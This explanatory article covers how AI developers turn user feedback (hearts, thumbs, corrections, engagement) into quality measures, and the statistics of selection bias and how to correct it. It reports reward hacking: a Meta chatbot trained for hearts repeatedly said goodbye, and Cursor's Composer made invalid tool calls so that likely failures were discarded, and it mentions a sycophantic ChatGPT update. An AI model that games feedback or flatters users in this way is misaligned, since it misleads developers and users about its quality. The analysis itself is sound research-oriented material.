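# Gaming, selection bias and manipulation in user feedback on AI systems

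## How user reactions are turned into a measure of quality

Companies that offer AI chatbots, coding assistants and similar products can check the answer to a sum or a chess problem against a known solution. No such solution exists for a wedding speech or advice about a difficult manager, so developers look at how users react. They count thumbs-up clicks, ask people to choose between two answers, check whether programmers keep the code an assistant wrote, and track how many people return the next day. The results influence which version of a system a company releases, where the system stands in public rankings, and what the next version learns in training.

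Search engines and recommendation systems have used user reactions to measure quality for decades, mostly through clicks. Chatbots give users much less to click on, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, so their developers have had to find other signals.

### From one answer to a decision

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete account of one such signal, from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Users who like a reply can press and hold on it and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The product logs each heart, and the researchers later label each message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. A message may get a 0 because the user disliked it, liked it but didn't react, or didn't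 know that hearts existed.

Dividing hearts by messages gives each version of the chatbot a single score, the heart ratio. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

Developers then use the measure to make decisions about new versions. Meta's team proposed blocking any new version with a lower predicted rate of heart reactions, and it also trained new versions to earn more hearts. At OpenAI, a small group of users tries each candidate model for ChatGPT before launch, and the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process because good results from it had just contributed to the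 launch of an update so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

### Three families of signal

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a vote. Its meaning seems clear, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". A vote between two answers is less informative than a rating in one respect, because the winning answer may still be bad.

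A correction stream is the flow of edits, reversals, retries and objections that follow a system's answers. The coding tool Cursor, since renamed Grok Build (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), has trained its Composer model on such a stream. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, treats an edit that stays in the programmer's code as a success and a dissatisfied follow-up message as a failure. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts the corrections that users write in ordinary chat into repeated or rephrased requests, complaints with a correction, complaints without one, and requests for clarification. Switching to another model is also a form of correction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, such switches helped to train the router that decided which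 model would handle a question.

An engagement metric measures how much or how often people use a system. GitHub tells companies trying its Copilot coding assistant to watch daily active users as a sign of whether interest is growing or declining. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines two such metrics for the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Breadth is the share of periods in a test week in which a user engaged, averaged over all users in the group. Depth is total use over the week, averaged over only those users who engaged at all. Depth can therefore rise because the lightest users stop using the characters altogether.

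Engagement and most corrections are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that developers interpret as a judgement. This can include behaviour far removed from anything the user meant to communicate. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read pairs of answers, and estimated their gaze by webcam. A model that used these traces predicted the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text.

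### Comparing two versions

In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. If enthusiasts could pick the new version, its results would look better regardless of its quality.

Han and colleagues use one million prompts per version and a heart rate of 0.1% in their calculation, which gives 1,000 hearts for the old chatbot. The version they trained hardest to earn hearts got 28% more, or 1,280. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between versions by about 48 hearts, so a gap of 280 is far larger than chance would be expected to produce. A more mildly trained version gained 97 hearts, about twice that typical shift. This result deserves less trust than its published significance level suggests, because the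 formula for chance variation treats the million prompts as independent trials. The test randomised users, and a single user may give as many as twenty hearts.

Even a flawless A/B test establishes only that the new version caused more heart reactions. Adding users to the test won't show whether more hearts mean better answers.

### From votes and hearts to scores

A vote gives a winner, and a ranking needs a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor *i* a score b_i and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

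P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(-(b_i - b_j)))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. If A beat B in 73 of 100 votes and B beat C in 73 of 100, the fit puts A about 1 above B and B about 1 above C. It then predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody ever compared the two. Arena, a public site where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models, builds its leaderboard this way, and Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes count only while the names are hidden.

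Giving each competitor a single score assumes that one number is enough to represent voters' preferences. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each is strong on a different kind of question, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

Many reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula. Developers train a reward model to predict human approval, then use its scores to guide the training of another model. They need one because training a chatbot means scoring a huge number of trial answers that no user sees. Nie and colleagues started with pairs of replies that paid annotators had compared. Their reward model scores each reply, the formula takes the difference between the two scores, and training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns a high probability to the annotators' choices.

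Han and colleagues knew only whether each message had received a heart and had no pairs of responses to compare, so they trained a classifier on a million messages to estimate the chance of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which the team had directly trained for hearts, the average estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that live users gave, where 1 would be perfect.

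Some developers skip the reward model and turn each reaction directly into a number. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified example for Tab, the Cursor feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. Training for this reward therefore favours showing a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

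Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming that programmers typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of rejected ones fell. Cursor wanted this result, but someone who saw only the 28% would probably think that programmers had accepted more suggestions.

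### What one wants to know and what the product records

A developer would like to know true quality, meaning the share of all interactions that users would judge satisfactory if all of them answered. The product records only what some users did. A measure based on those records can differ from true quality in at least three ways, which are worth separating because they have different causes.

Selection bias is error that arises when interactions with feedback differ from those without it, and it can occur even if no user misbehaves. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, studied BlenderBot 3, an earlier Meta chatbot that was open to adults in the United States. Users gave about as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, but paid crowdworkers judged 83% of the bot's messages good. Part of that gap is disagreement between users and crowdworkers.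 But users also reacted disproportionately to bad messages. The crowdworkers judged rated and unrated messages separately, and their figures imply that they considered about 68% of the rated messages good, compared with 82.5% of the unrated ones.

Gaming means raising a feedback signal without raising quality, and either a system in training or its developer can do it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model in training learns to score well in a way its designers did not intend. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat. Han and colleagues found "bye" in 0.72% of the ordinary chatbot's messages and in 2.8% of messages from the version trained most strongly to earn hearts. That version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had given no sign of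 leaving.

Gaming can also create selection bias. Cursor at first discarded every training example in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then discarded.

Manipulation means sending feedback to move a score or a model rather than to report an experience. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers in a week, users rate 1% of them, and 70% of the ratings are positive. A group that sends 1,000 false thumbs-down, on just 0.1% of the answers, pulls the positive share below 64%. So few false ratings are enough because the response rate (the share of interactions that receive explicit feedback) is low. Hostile users are also fairly common. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's participants as adversarial or toxic in conversation, though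 people who goad a bot don't necessarily send it false ratings.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and its documentation treats a rise in that rate as a sign of increasing trust and usefulness. But short, simple suggestions are easy to accept and save little work, and the company concluded that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour such suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company responded by also optimising for the number of characters that programmers accept and then keep.

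Flaws in a signal matter more when a developer trains a chatbot on it than when they only measure with it. If hearts are used only for measurement, they haven't shaped the chatbot's answers, so those answers have no special tendency to be ones that the signal scores wrongly. Training tries out many answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether they score high because they are good or because the score is wrong. Answers with mistakenly high scores may be rare at first, but training makes them more common. Using the same metric to choose among several finished versions of the chatbot has a similar but weaker effect.

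Meta's two projects failed at different steps. In the hearts experiment, the reward model kept predicting hearts correctly, and users did give them, but hearts stopped tracking quality, as the average score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%. In the project by Nie and colleagues, the reward model no longer predicted how users would react. On user traffic, it rated the twelfth version of the character chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure, but in the live test engagement breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

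They could see the failure because they had kept the live test separate from the score they trained on. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same signal has no such check, since training would produce a high score whether or not the system had improved.

### Why developers use these signals anyway

User feedback is attractive partly because it comes from real tasks. Developers can train a coding model in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues note that a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. Paid annotators are real people, but they follow the developer's guidelines, and their priorities may differ from those of a user who wants help with a text message.

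Annotators also cost money. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT* relays a 404 Media report that one rater of ChatGPT answers in North America earned more than $50 an hour. At one answer a minute, that is over 80 cents per judgement. Users give feedback for free, but few do so. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Signals recorded from ordinary use accumulate quickly. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

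User reactions also contain information that a model cannot easily supply for itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it in 53% and 26%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because a fix was defined as addressing the complaint, which only one of the two revisions had used. The automatic scoring also agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations. On answers with deliberately planted errors, where agreement was strong, feedback still raised the large model's rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

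A strong AI model, used as a judge in place of users, did badly on the real conversations. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time if the large model had written both revisions, and 54% of the time if the small model had.

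## Who gives feedback, and how far that shifts the average

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, and users would rate 80% of them satisfactory if they all gave feedback. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 4% of the time. The 800,000 satisfactory conversations then produce 8,000 thumbs-up, and the 200,000 unsatisfactory ones produce 8,000 thumbs-down. The developer's dashboard therefore shows 50% positive ratings.

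Nobody in this example lies or clicks the wrong button. The error of 30 percentage points arises because dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond. This is easiest to see in odds. There are four good conversations for every bad one, but each bad one is four times as likely to get a rating, so the ratings split one to one. In general,

dashboard odds = true odds / k

where k is the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users. Only the ratio matters. If every dissatisfied user responded and a quarter of the satisfied ones did, the developer would have 400,000 ratings and the dashboard would still read 50%.

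Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random" because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. By contrast, if a faulty server lost every tenth rating regardless of its content, the developer would have fewer ratings but about the same average.

The developer can't find the error by studying the ratings more closely. A million conversations with 8,000 ratings of each kind could also come from a chatbot with a true quality of 50% whose users all respond 1.6% of the time, or from one with a true quality of 20% whose satisfied users respond 4% of the time and dissatisfied users 1%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes this as a problem with two equations and three unknowns. The developer knows how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down the product received, but not its quality or either response rate. Any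 correction method therefore needs information from another source.

### Comparing two versions

Despite the bias, a better version still gets a better score if k stays the same. But a new version can change how readily people complain, as well as how often they have something to complain about. For example, it might apologise more gracefully when it fails, or make mistakes that annoy people less. The table shows four versions, each with a million conversations.

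| Version | True quality | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 1% | 4% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 50% |
| Fewer complaints | 80% | 1% | 2% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 67% |
| Fewer complaints, worse answers | 75% | 1% | 2% | 7,500 | 5,000 | 60% |
| Fewer complaints, worse answers, more praise | 75% | 1.2% | 2% | 9,000 | 5,000 | 64% |

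The second version scores 17 points higher than the original though it is no better, and the third scores 10 points higher though it is worse.

Random assignment in an A/B test doesn't fix this problem, because the new version does cause the higher score, by changing who responds. With a million conversations for each version, the 10-point gap between the original and the third version is about 17 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so the worse product's higher score would be highly statistically significant.

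A developer can sometimes detect a change in response rates from the separate counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If both response rates had stayed the same, a change in quality would have moved the two counts in opposite directions. In the third version both counts fell, so people's willingness to rate must have changed. In the fourth version thumbs-up rose and thumbs-down fell, so a developer could not detect the change this way. Quality fell from 80% to 75%, but the counts are exactly what a developer would see if response rates had stayed constant and quality had risen from 75% to 84%.

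*From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues at Amazon, compares user feedback on a company chatbot before and after an update in early 2025, and its results disagree. In a sample of rated questions, positive feedback rose by about 16 percentage points after adjusting for users' roles and length of service. The team then used automatic scores of the chatbot's answers to estimate how users would have rated a much larger sample of questions, most of them unrated, and this estimate fell by about 6 points. The unadjusted counts for the two months show a slight fall, from 17% positive to 15%.

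These figures don't show whether the update helped. Amazon didn't assign users to the two versions at random, and the team trained its model to predict ratings using those from the same minority who had volunteered them. But a developer who looked only at the adjusted ratings would have called the update a clear success.

### Why more ratings of the same kind do not help

The usual remedy for an unreliable average is more data. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why that fails here, using an identity that splits the error of any such average into three parts:

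error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the dashboard figure minus true quality. The response rate is f, σ is the standard deviation of quality across conversations, and ρ is the correlation between responding and quality. This correlation is zero if users are equally likely to rate good and bad conversations, and negative if they are more likely to rate bad ones.

In the example, 16,000 of the million conversations get a rating, so f is 0.016 and the middle term is about 7.84. Each conversation counts as 1 if satisfactory and 0 if not, so σ is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. The correlation is about −0.096. Multiplying the correlation, the middle term and σ gives −0.30, so the dashboard figure is 30 points too low.

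The identity is algebraic, so it holds whatever people's reasons for responding. One can check it by counting conversations. Those that are both good and rated make up 0.8% of the total. If responding were unrelated to quality, they would make up 80% of the 1.6% that get a rating, or 1.28%. Dividing the shortfall of 0.48 percentage points by the 1.6% response rate gives the error of 30 percentage points. The correlation expresses the same shortfall on a scale from −1 to 1.

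A correlation of −0.096 sounds harmless, and in many fields researchers would barely mention it. But when the response rate is low, the middle term multiplies it several times over. Meng measures the damage by asking how large a truly random sample would have to be to do equally well, on average. The answer is approximately

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

which comes to 1.8 in the example. The 16,000 ratings carry about as much information about quality as two conversations picked at random, with an honest verdict from both users. A random sample of 100 would typically miss the true figure by only 4 points.

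Meng's project began when an agency asked whether a 5% survey sample was more trustworthy than administrative records covering 80% of the population. Meng then applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election, using a large election survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

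Now suppose the chatbot becomes ten times as popular and nothing else changes. The developer has 160,000 ratings, and the dashboard still shows 50%. The standard margin of error, which accounts only for chance, shrinks from about 0.8 points to about 0.2. The estimate looks more precise but is just as wrong, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

Persuading a larger share of users to respond doesn't necessarily help either. If both groups double their response rates, to 2% and 8%, the middle term of the identity falls from 7.8 to 5.5, but the correlation grows from −0.096 to −0.136, and the error stays at 30 points. The error shrinks when the ratio between the two rates moves closer to 1. A prompt that added 10 percentage points to each original rate, making them 11% and 14%, would bring the dashboard to 76%.

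Meng could calculate the correlation for 2016 because the election results showed how people had voted. The survey alone was not enough, because it had no data on people who didn't respond. Chatbot developers also lack data on users who don't give feedback, and they have no equivalent of an election result to show what those users think.

### How few people respond

Response rates in real products are about as low as in the example, though they are hard to compare because some researchers count single messages and others count whole conversations. BlenderBot 3's users gave feedback unusually often in 2022. Xu and colleagues report that 31% of them gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down and that 19% of conversations contained a rating, but users rated only about 4% of the bot's messages.

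In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 professional programmers who regularly used a coding assistant inside Google, over nine weeks in spring 2025. The programmers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of conversations. The researchers attribute the low rates to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. Users of the Amazon chatbot rated 4% of their questions in February 2025 and 3% in March, and more than four-fifths of those ratings were negative. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, put the rating rate for deployed systems at 0.5% to 5%.

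Feedback rates can be much higher when people have agreed to take part in a study. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* describes a trial whose 11 participants were supposed to give feedback after each completed analysis.

The 2026 trial collected 96 pieces of feedback over 111 conversations (86%). Even the least responsive participant gave feedback for two-thirds of conversations. With so few conversations lacking feedback, differences between people who respond and those who don't can distort the average much less.

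### Which conversations get a rating

Crowdworkers' verdicts on BlenderBot 3's messages make it possible, as is rarely the case, to measure how much more readily users rate bad answers than good ones. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that users rated about 3.3% of the messages that crowdworkers considered good and 6.8% of those they considered bad. The ratio, k, is therefore about 2, half its value in the example.

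A ratio of 2 explains less than half of the gap between the crowdworkers' judgments and the users'. The rest is mainly because users gave a thumbs-down to many messages that crowdworkers thought were fine.

Morandi and Viswanathan treat values of k between 1.5 and 6 as typical. Over that range, the dashboard for a chatbot with a true quality of 80% could show anywhere from 73% (at k = 1.5) down to 40% (at k = 6).

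The topic of a conversation can have a similar effect, even if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. Suppose that 900,000 of the million conversations are everyday questions, with 85% quality and a response rate of 0.5%. The other 100,000 are difficult coding problems, with 35% quality and a response rate of 10%. Overall quality is still 80%, but 10,000 of the 14,500 ratings come from the coding problems, so the dashboard shows just over 50%. The twentyfold difference in response rates is within the range that Morandi and Viswanathan cite for deployed systems, where rates differ between topics by 10 to 1 up to 30 to 1.

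Gupta and Morandi's *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a production system in which 34% of ratings were positive, while its estimated quality was 83%. If the whole gap arose because dissatisfied users were more willing to respond, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied users. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between types of interaction, since response rates varied between them by more than 28 to 1.

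The 34% is a count of real ratings, but the 83% is a model's estimate. Morandi and Viswanathan later tested the core method from the 2025 document on simulated feedback, where they knew the right answer was 62%, and the method gave 36%. It corrected too little in that test, so the case is still decent evidence that ratings can be far too pessimistic, but it doesn't establish that the system satisfied 83% of its users.

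### Which people give ratings

*Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who had used AI or data science tools before were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had never given feedback, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could, which suggests that a more visible button could change who responds as well as how many.

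The survey also has a selection problem. The researchers recruited through their own networks and a paid survey platform, and 76% of respondents had used the thumbs buttons. More than half of those reported doing so at least every second time they used ChatGPT, which seems too high given the response rates that companies see. The respondents probably rated more often than most users do, or overestimated how often they rated.

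Hostile users may be less of a problem in the ratings than in the conversations. Users who tried to provoke BlenderBot 3 were apparently less interested in rating it. In adversarial conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of messages and a thumbs-down to about 1.6%, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% in ordinary conversations.

A complaint is also weaker evidence of an unhappy user than it may seem. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) examined two voluntary surveys and found that people who wrote positive comments were usually satisfied overall, but many who wrote negative comments were satisfied too. They may have hoped the company would fix something. A thumbs-down can be an accurate rating of one bad answer but poor evidence of how the user's other conversations went.

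### Strong opinions and the J-shaped curve

These problems appeared in online shopping long before chatbots. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006), Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang studied product reviews on Amazon. Many products had a lot of five-star reviews, a smaller cluster of one-star reviews and few in between, which forms a rough J shape on a chart. When the researchers asked everyone in a group of students to rate a music CD, most ratings fell in the middle.

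Their explanation was that people write reviews to brag or to moan, and that those with moderate opinions seldom bother. In later work they added that people mostly buy products they expect to like, so the pool of possible reviewers is favourable from the start. This helps to explain why five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews.

When ratings are J-shaped, the average can reflect almost no reviewer's opinion. A product with mostly five-star and one-star reviews might average 3.9, although few of its reviewers thought it deserved about a four. Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings hide this problem because they offer no middle option. A chatbot whose answers are nearly all mediocre could receive ratings from a few enthusiastic users and a few angry ones, and its dashboard would look the same as if its answers alternated between brilliant and useless.

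Users who don't give feedback aren't always satisfied. Savio's *Is Your Customer Feedback Biased?* summarizes a study of customer satisfaction ratings by Kunwoo Park, Meeyoung Cha and Eunhee Rhim, which concluded that most customers who didn't respond would probably have been dissatisfied. In the million-conversation example, if dissatisfied users were half as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the dashboard would show 89% instead of 50%. A developer who assumes that ratings are always too harsh could therefore correct them in the wrong direction.

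### When earlier ratings influence later ones

Meng's identity covers errors in who responds and assumes that the ratings are sincere and independent. That assumption can fail when people see what others have said. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a news site where users voted on one another's comments. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments to receive one upvote, one downvote or no added vote.

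Researchers chose comments at random and gave some an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote. The first person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too. The effect accumulated, leaving these comments with average ratings 25% higher than untouched ones. The artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to cancel them out with upvotes. Because the comments were chosen at random, differences in quality can't explain the result.

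App store users can see earlier star ratings before leaving their own, and a few generous early reviews may raise the ones that follow. A thousand later ratings are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings inside a chatbot normally avoid this influence because other users can't see them.

### Users who leave

The most dissatisfied users may stop using a product and so stop rating it. In the Google study, programmers who stopped using the coding assistant had tended to write more negative messages in the preceding weeks. The correlation was only 0.15, and people abandon tools for many other reasons, but it was in the expected direction.

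Users can also come to regret following a chatbot's advice after the conversation has ended. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, partly to look for signs that users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways they later regretted. It found such signs in 0.018% of conversations. The researchers regard their figures as a probable lower bound, because users who regret following the advice may never come back to say so.

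A product's ratings can improve without any change to the product if dissatisfied users leave. Suppose the million conversations come from a million people who each use the chatbot once a month. It always satisfies 80% of them and never satisfies the rest. Half the remaining dissatisfied users leave after each month, and nobody new joins. With the original response rates of 1% and 4%, the dashboard shows 50% in the first month. In the second month, 100,000 dissatisfied users remain and the dashboard shows 67%. In the third, 50,000 remain and it shows 80%.

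True quality also rises, from 80% to 89% and then 94%, because it counts only conversations that take place. Even a perfect survey of current users would miss the 150,000 people who had given up. The same can happen during a long A/B test. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but if one version drives its dissatisfied users away faster, the people left to rate it will be the ones who like it.

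## Estimating quality when most users stay silent

If a developer knows k, the response rate of dissatisfied users relative to that of satisfied ones, one line of arithmetic removes the bias. With p as the positive share on the dashboard, true quality is

q = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

In the million-conversation example, p was 50% and k was 4, and the formula gives the correct 80%.

A developer can't tell from the ratings alone how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied ones. If 50% of ratings are positive, the true share of satisfied users is 50% when both groups are equally likely to respond, 67% when dissatisfied users are twice as likely, and 86% when they are six times as likely. The developer has to either make an assumption about who responds or collect answers from people who would otherwise have stayed silent.

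Even when k is unknown, the formula shows how much a conclusion depends on it. *Who's in Charge?* reports that 75.7% of the thumbs ratings in its Claude data were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. If k was between 1.5 and 6, October's true quality was between 82% and 95%. The fall in November is harder to interpret, because a rise of just 13% in k would have produced it with no change in quality. The researchers warn that people who click the buttons are self-selected, and they advise against comparing absolute rates in this data with those in general traffic.

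### Correcting for topic

Some of the bias comes from differences between topics, and a developer can remove that part without knowing k. The earlier chatbot's dashboard showed just over 50% because most of its ratings came from difficult coding problems. Its everyday ratings were 85% positive and its coding ratings 35%, but everyday questions make up 90% of all conversations in the developer's logs. Weighting each topic's rating by its share of conversations gives the correct figure of 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%. Statisticians call this method post-stratification.

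Inverse-probability weighting weights each rating by one divided by the chance that such a conversation gets rated. With response rates of 0.5% for everyday questions and 10% for coding, an everyday rating stands for 200 conversations and a coding rating for 10. If the chances depend only on topic, this is the same calculation as post-stratification. Weighting is more flexible, though, because a developer can predict the chance of a rating from many features at once, such as the length of the conversation and how long the person has used the product. It also adds random error, since a few heavily weighted ratings can dominate the average. If nobody ever rates a certain kind of conversation, weighting can't correct for the missing ratings.

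Both methods assume that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to respond. If dissatisfied users are instead four times as likely to respond in both topics, the everyday ratings will be 59% positive and the coding ratings 12%, and post-stratification will give 54% instead of 80%. Splitting the topics more finely won't help if, within a narrow topic such as password resets, people who get a bad answer are still more likely to rate it than people who get a good one.

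Weighting the ratings would correct the estimate if the developer had the right weights. In the million-conversation example, each thumbs-up should count as 100 conversations and each thumbs-down as 25, which gives 800,000 satisfactory conversations and 200,000 unsatisfactory ones. Developers normally estimate weights by comparing rated conversations with unrated ones. This works for topic or length, which the logs record for all conversations, but nobody knows whether the users in the unrated conversations were satisfied.

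### Learning from random ratings of songs and coats

Researchers who study recommender systems encountered this problem well before chatbots became popular. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) used data from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where listeners could rate any song they heard. In 2006 the researchers also asked volunteers to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. The volunteers gave high ratings much less often to the random songs than to songs they had chosen to rate.

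With both sets of ratings, the researchers could estimate response rates for 400 listeners. For five-star songs, they divided the share of all listener–song pairs that had a recorded five-star rating by the share of random songs that received five stars. They estimated that listeners had rated 22.5% of the songs they would give five stars, 6.3% of those they would give four, and 1.4% of those they would give one. This is the opposite of the usual pattern for chatbots, partly because LaunchCast let people steer their station towards music they liked. A value of k measured on one product may therefore be badly wrong for another.

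A model that used these response rates predicted the ratings of random songs with an average error of 0.71 stars, compared with 1.21 for a model without them. Most of this improvement disappeared when Marlin and colleagues used the measured rates only as a starting point and let the model adjust them to fit the ordinary ratings. The adjusted model tended to treat nearly every missing rating as a two, because the ordinary ratings contained too little information to rule this out.

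Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied inverse-probability weighting to recommender systems. In one test, they filled in every rating in a set of film data so they could calculate true errors, then revealed only 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones. They compared two flawed rating predictors. The first gave five stars to many films that deserved one, for a true average error of 0.102 stars. The second gave five stars to films that deserved four, for a true error of 0.026. Measured on the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173 respectively, so the worse system looked far better because few one-star films were visible. With the correct weights, the estimates matched the true errors.

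The researchers had set the chances of a rating themselves in that test, but with real users they had to estimate them. For the Yahoo songs they used a small sample of random ratings, and the weights cut the squared error of their predictions by 48%. For an experiment in which 290 paid workers shopped for coats, they used only recorded features such as the shopper's age group and the type of coat, and the error fell by 9%. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the random ratings may not explain the whole gap. But one would expect a smaller gain for the coats if age and coat type are poor predictors of whether a person liked the coat.

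Later methods also use a few randomly collected ratings to correct weights estimated from biased ratings. Such random ratings are costly and therefore few, according to *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023).

### Modelling the decision to respond

In 1979, the economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate the link between whether people respond and the outcome being measured. The classic application is wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. People who could earn more may also be more likely to work, so the average wage of workers is an unreliable estimate of what everyone else would earn.

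Heckman's model has two equations. In a chatbot version, one would describe how satisfied a user is and the other how inclined the user is to respond. Each includes a part that the recorded features can't explain, and the model assumes that these two hidden parts follow a joint bell-curve distribution with correlation r. Among users with the same recorded features,

average satisfaction of responders = average satisfaction of everyone + r × σ × λ

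Here σ is the spread of the hidden part of satisfaction. The quantity λ depends only on the response rate. It is large when few people respond and falls to zero when everyone does. If dissatisfied users respond more, r is negative and responders look less happy than users as a whole. (Thumbs ratings need a variant for yes-or-no outcomes, which works on the same principle.)

To estimate r reliably, a developer needs something that changes how many people respond without changing how satisfied they are. Showing a larger feedback button to a random half of users might do it. If the share of positive ratings changes when more people respond, this suggests that responders differ from other users, and the developer can use the model to estimate what the share would be if everyone responded.

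That extrapolation depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. True quality in the million-conversation example is 80%. If a larger button doubled both response rates, the dashboard would stay at 50%, so the fitted model would estimate no selection bias and 50% quality. If the button instead added 10 percentage points to each rate, the dashboard would rise to 76%, and the model would estimate quality at about 95%. Even with the larger button, fewer than one user in eight would respond, so the estimate for everyone else would rest on the assumed curve.

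### A Bayesian correction tested on simulated feedback

In 2026, Morandi and Viswanathan gave their model a range of plausible values for k instead of estimating it from the ratings. This range is called a prior in Bayesian statistics, which is a way to combine starting beliefs with data and measure how much uncertainty remains.

The researchers needed data for which they knew the true quality, so they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four AI-written answers scored by GPT-4. They sampled 5,000 prompts, which gave 20,000 answers, and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory. They treated the share of satisfactory answers, 62.5%, as the true quality. Software then grouped the prompts by meaning into 18 topics.

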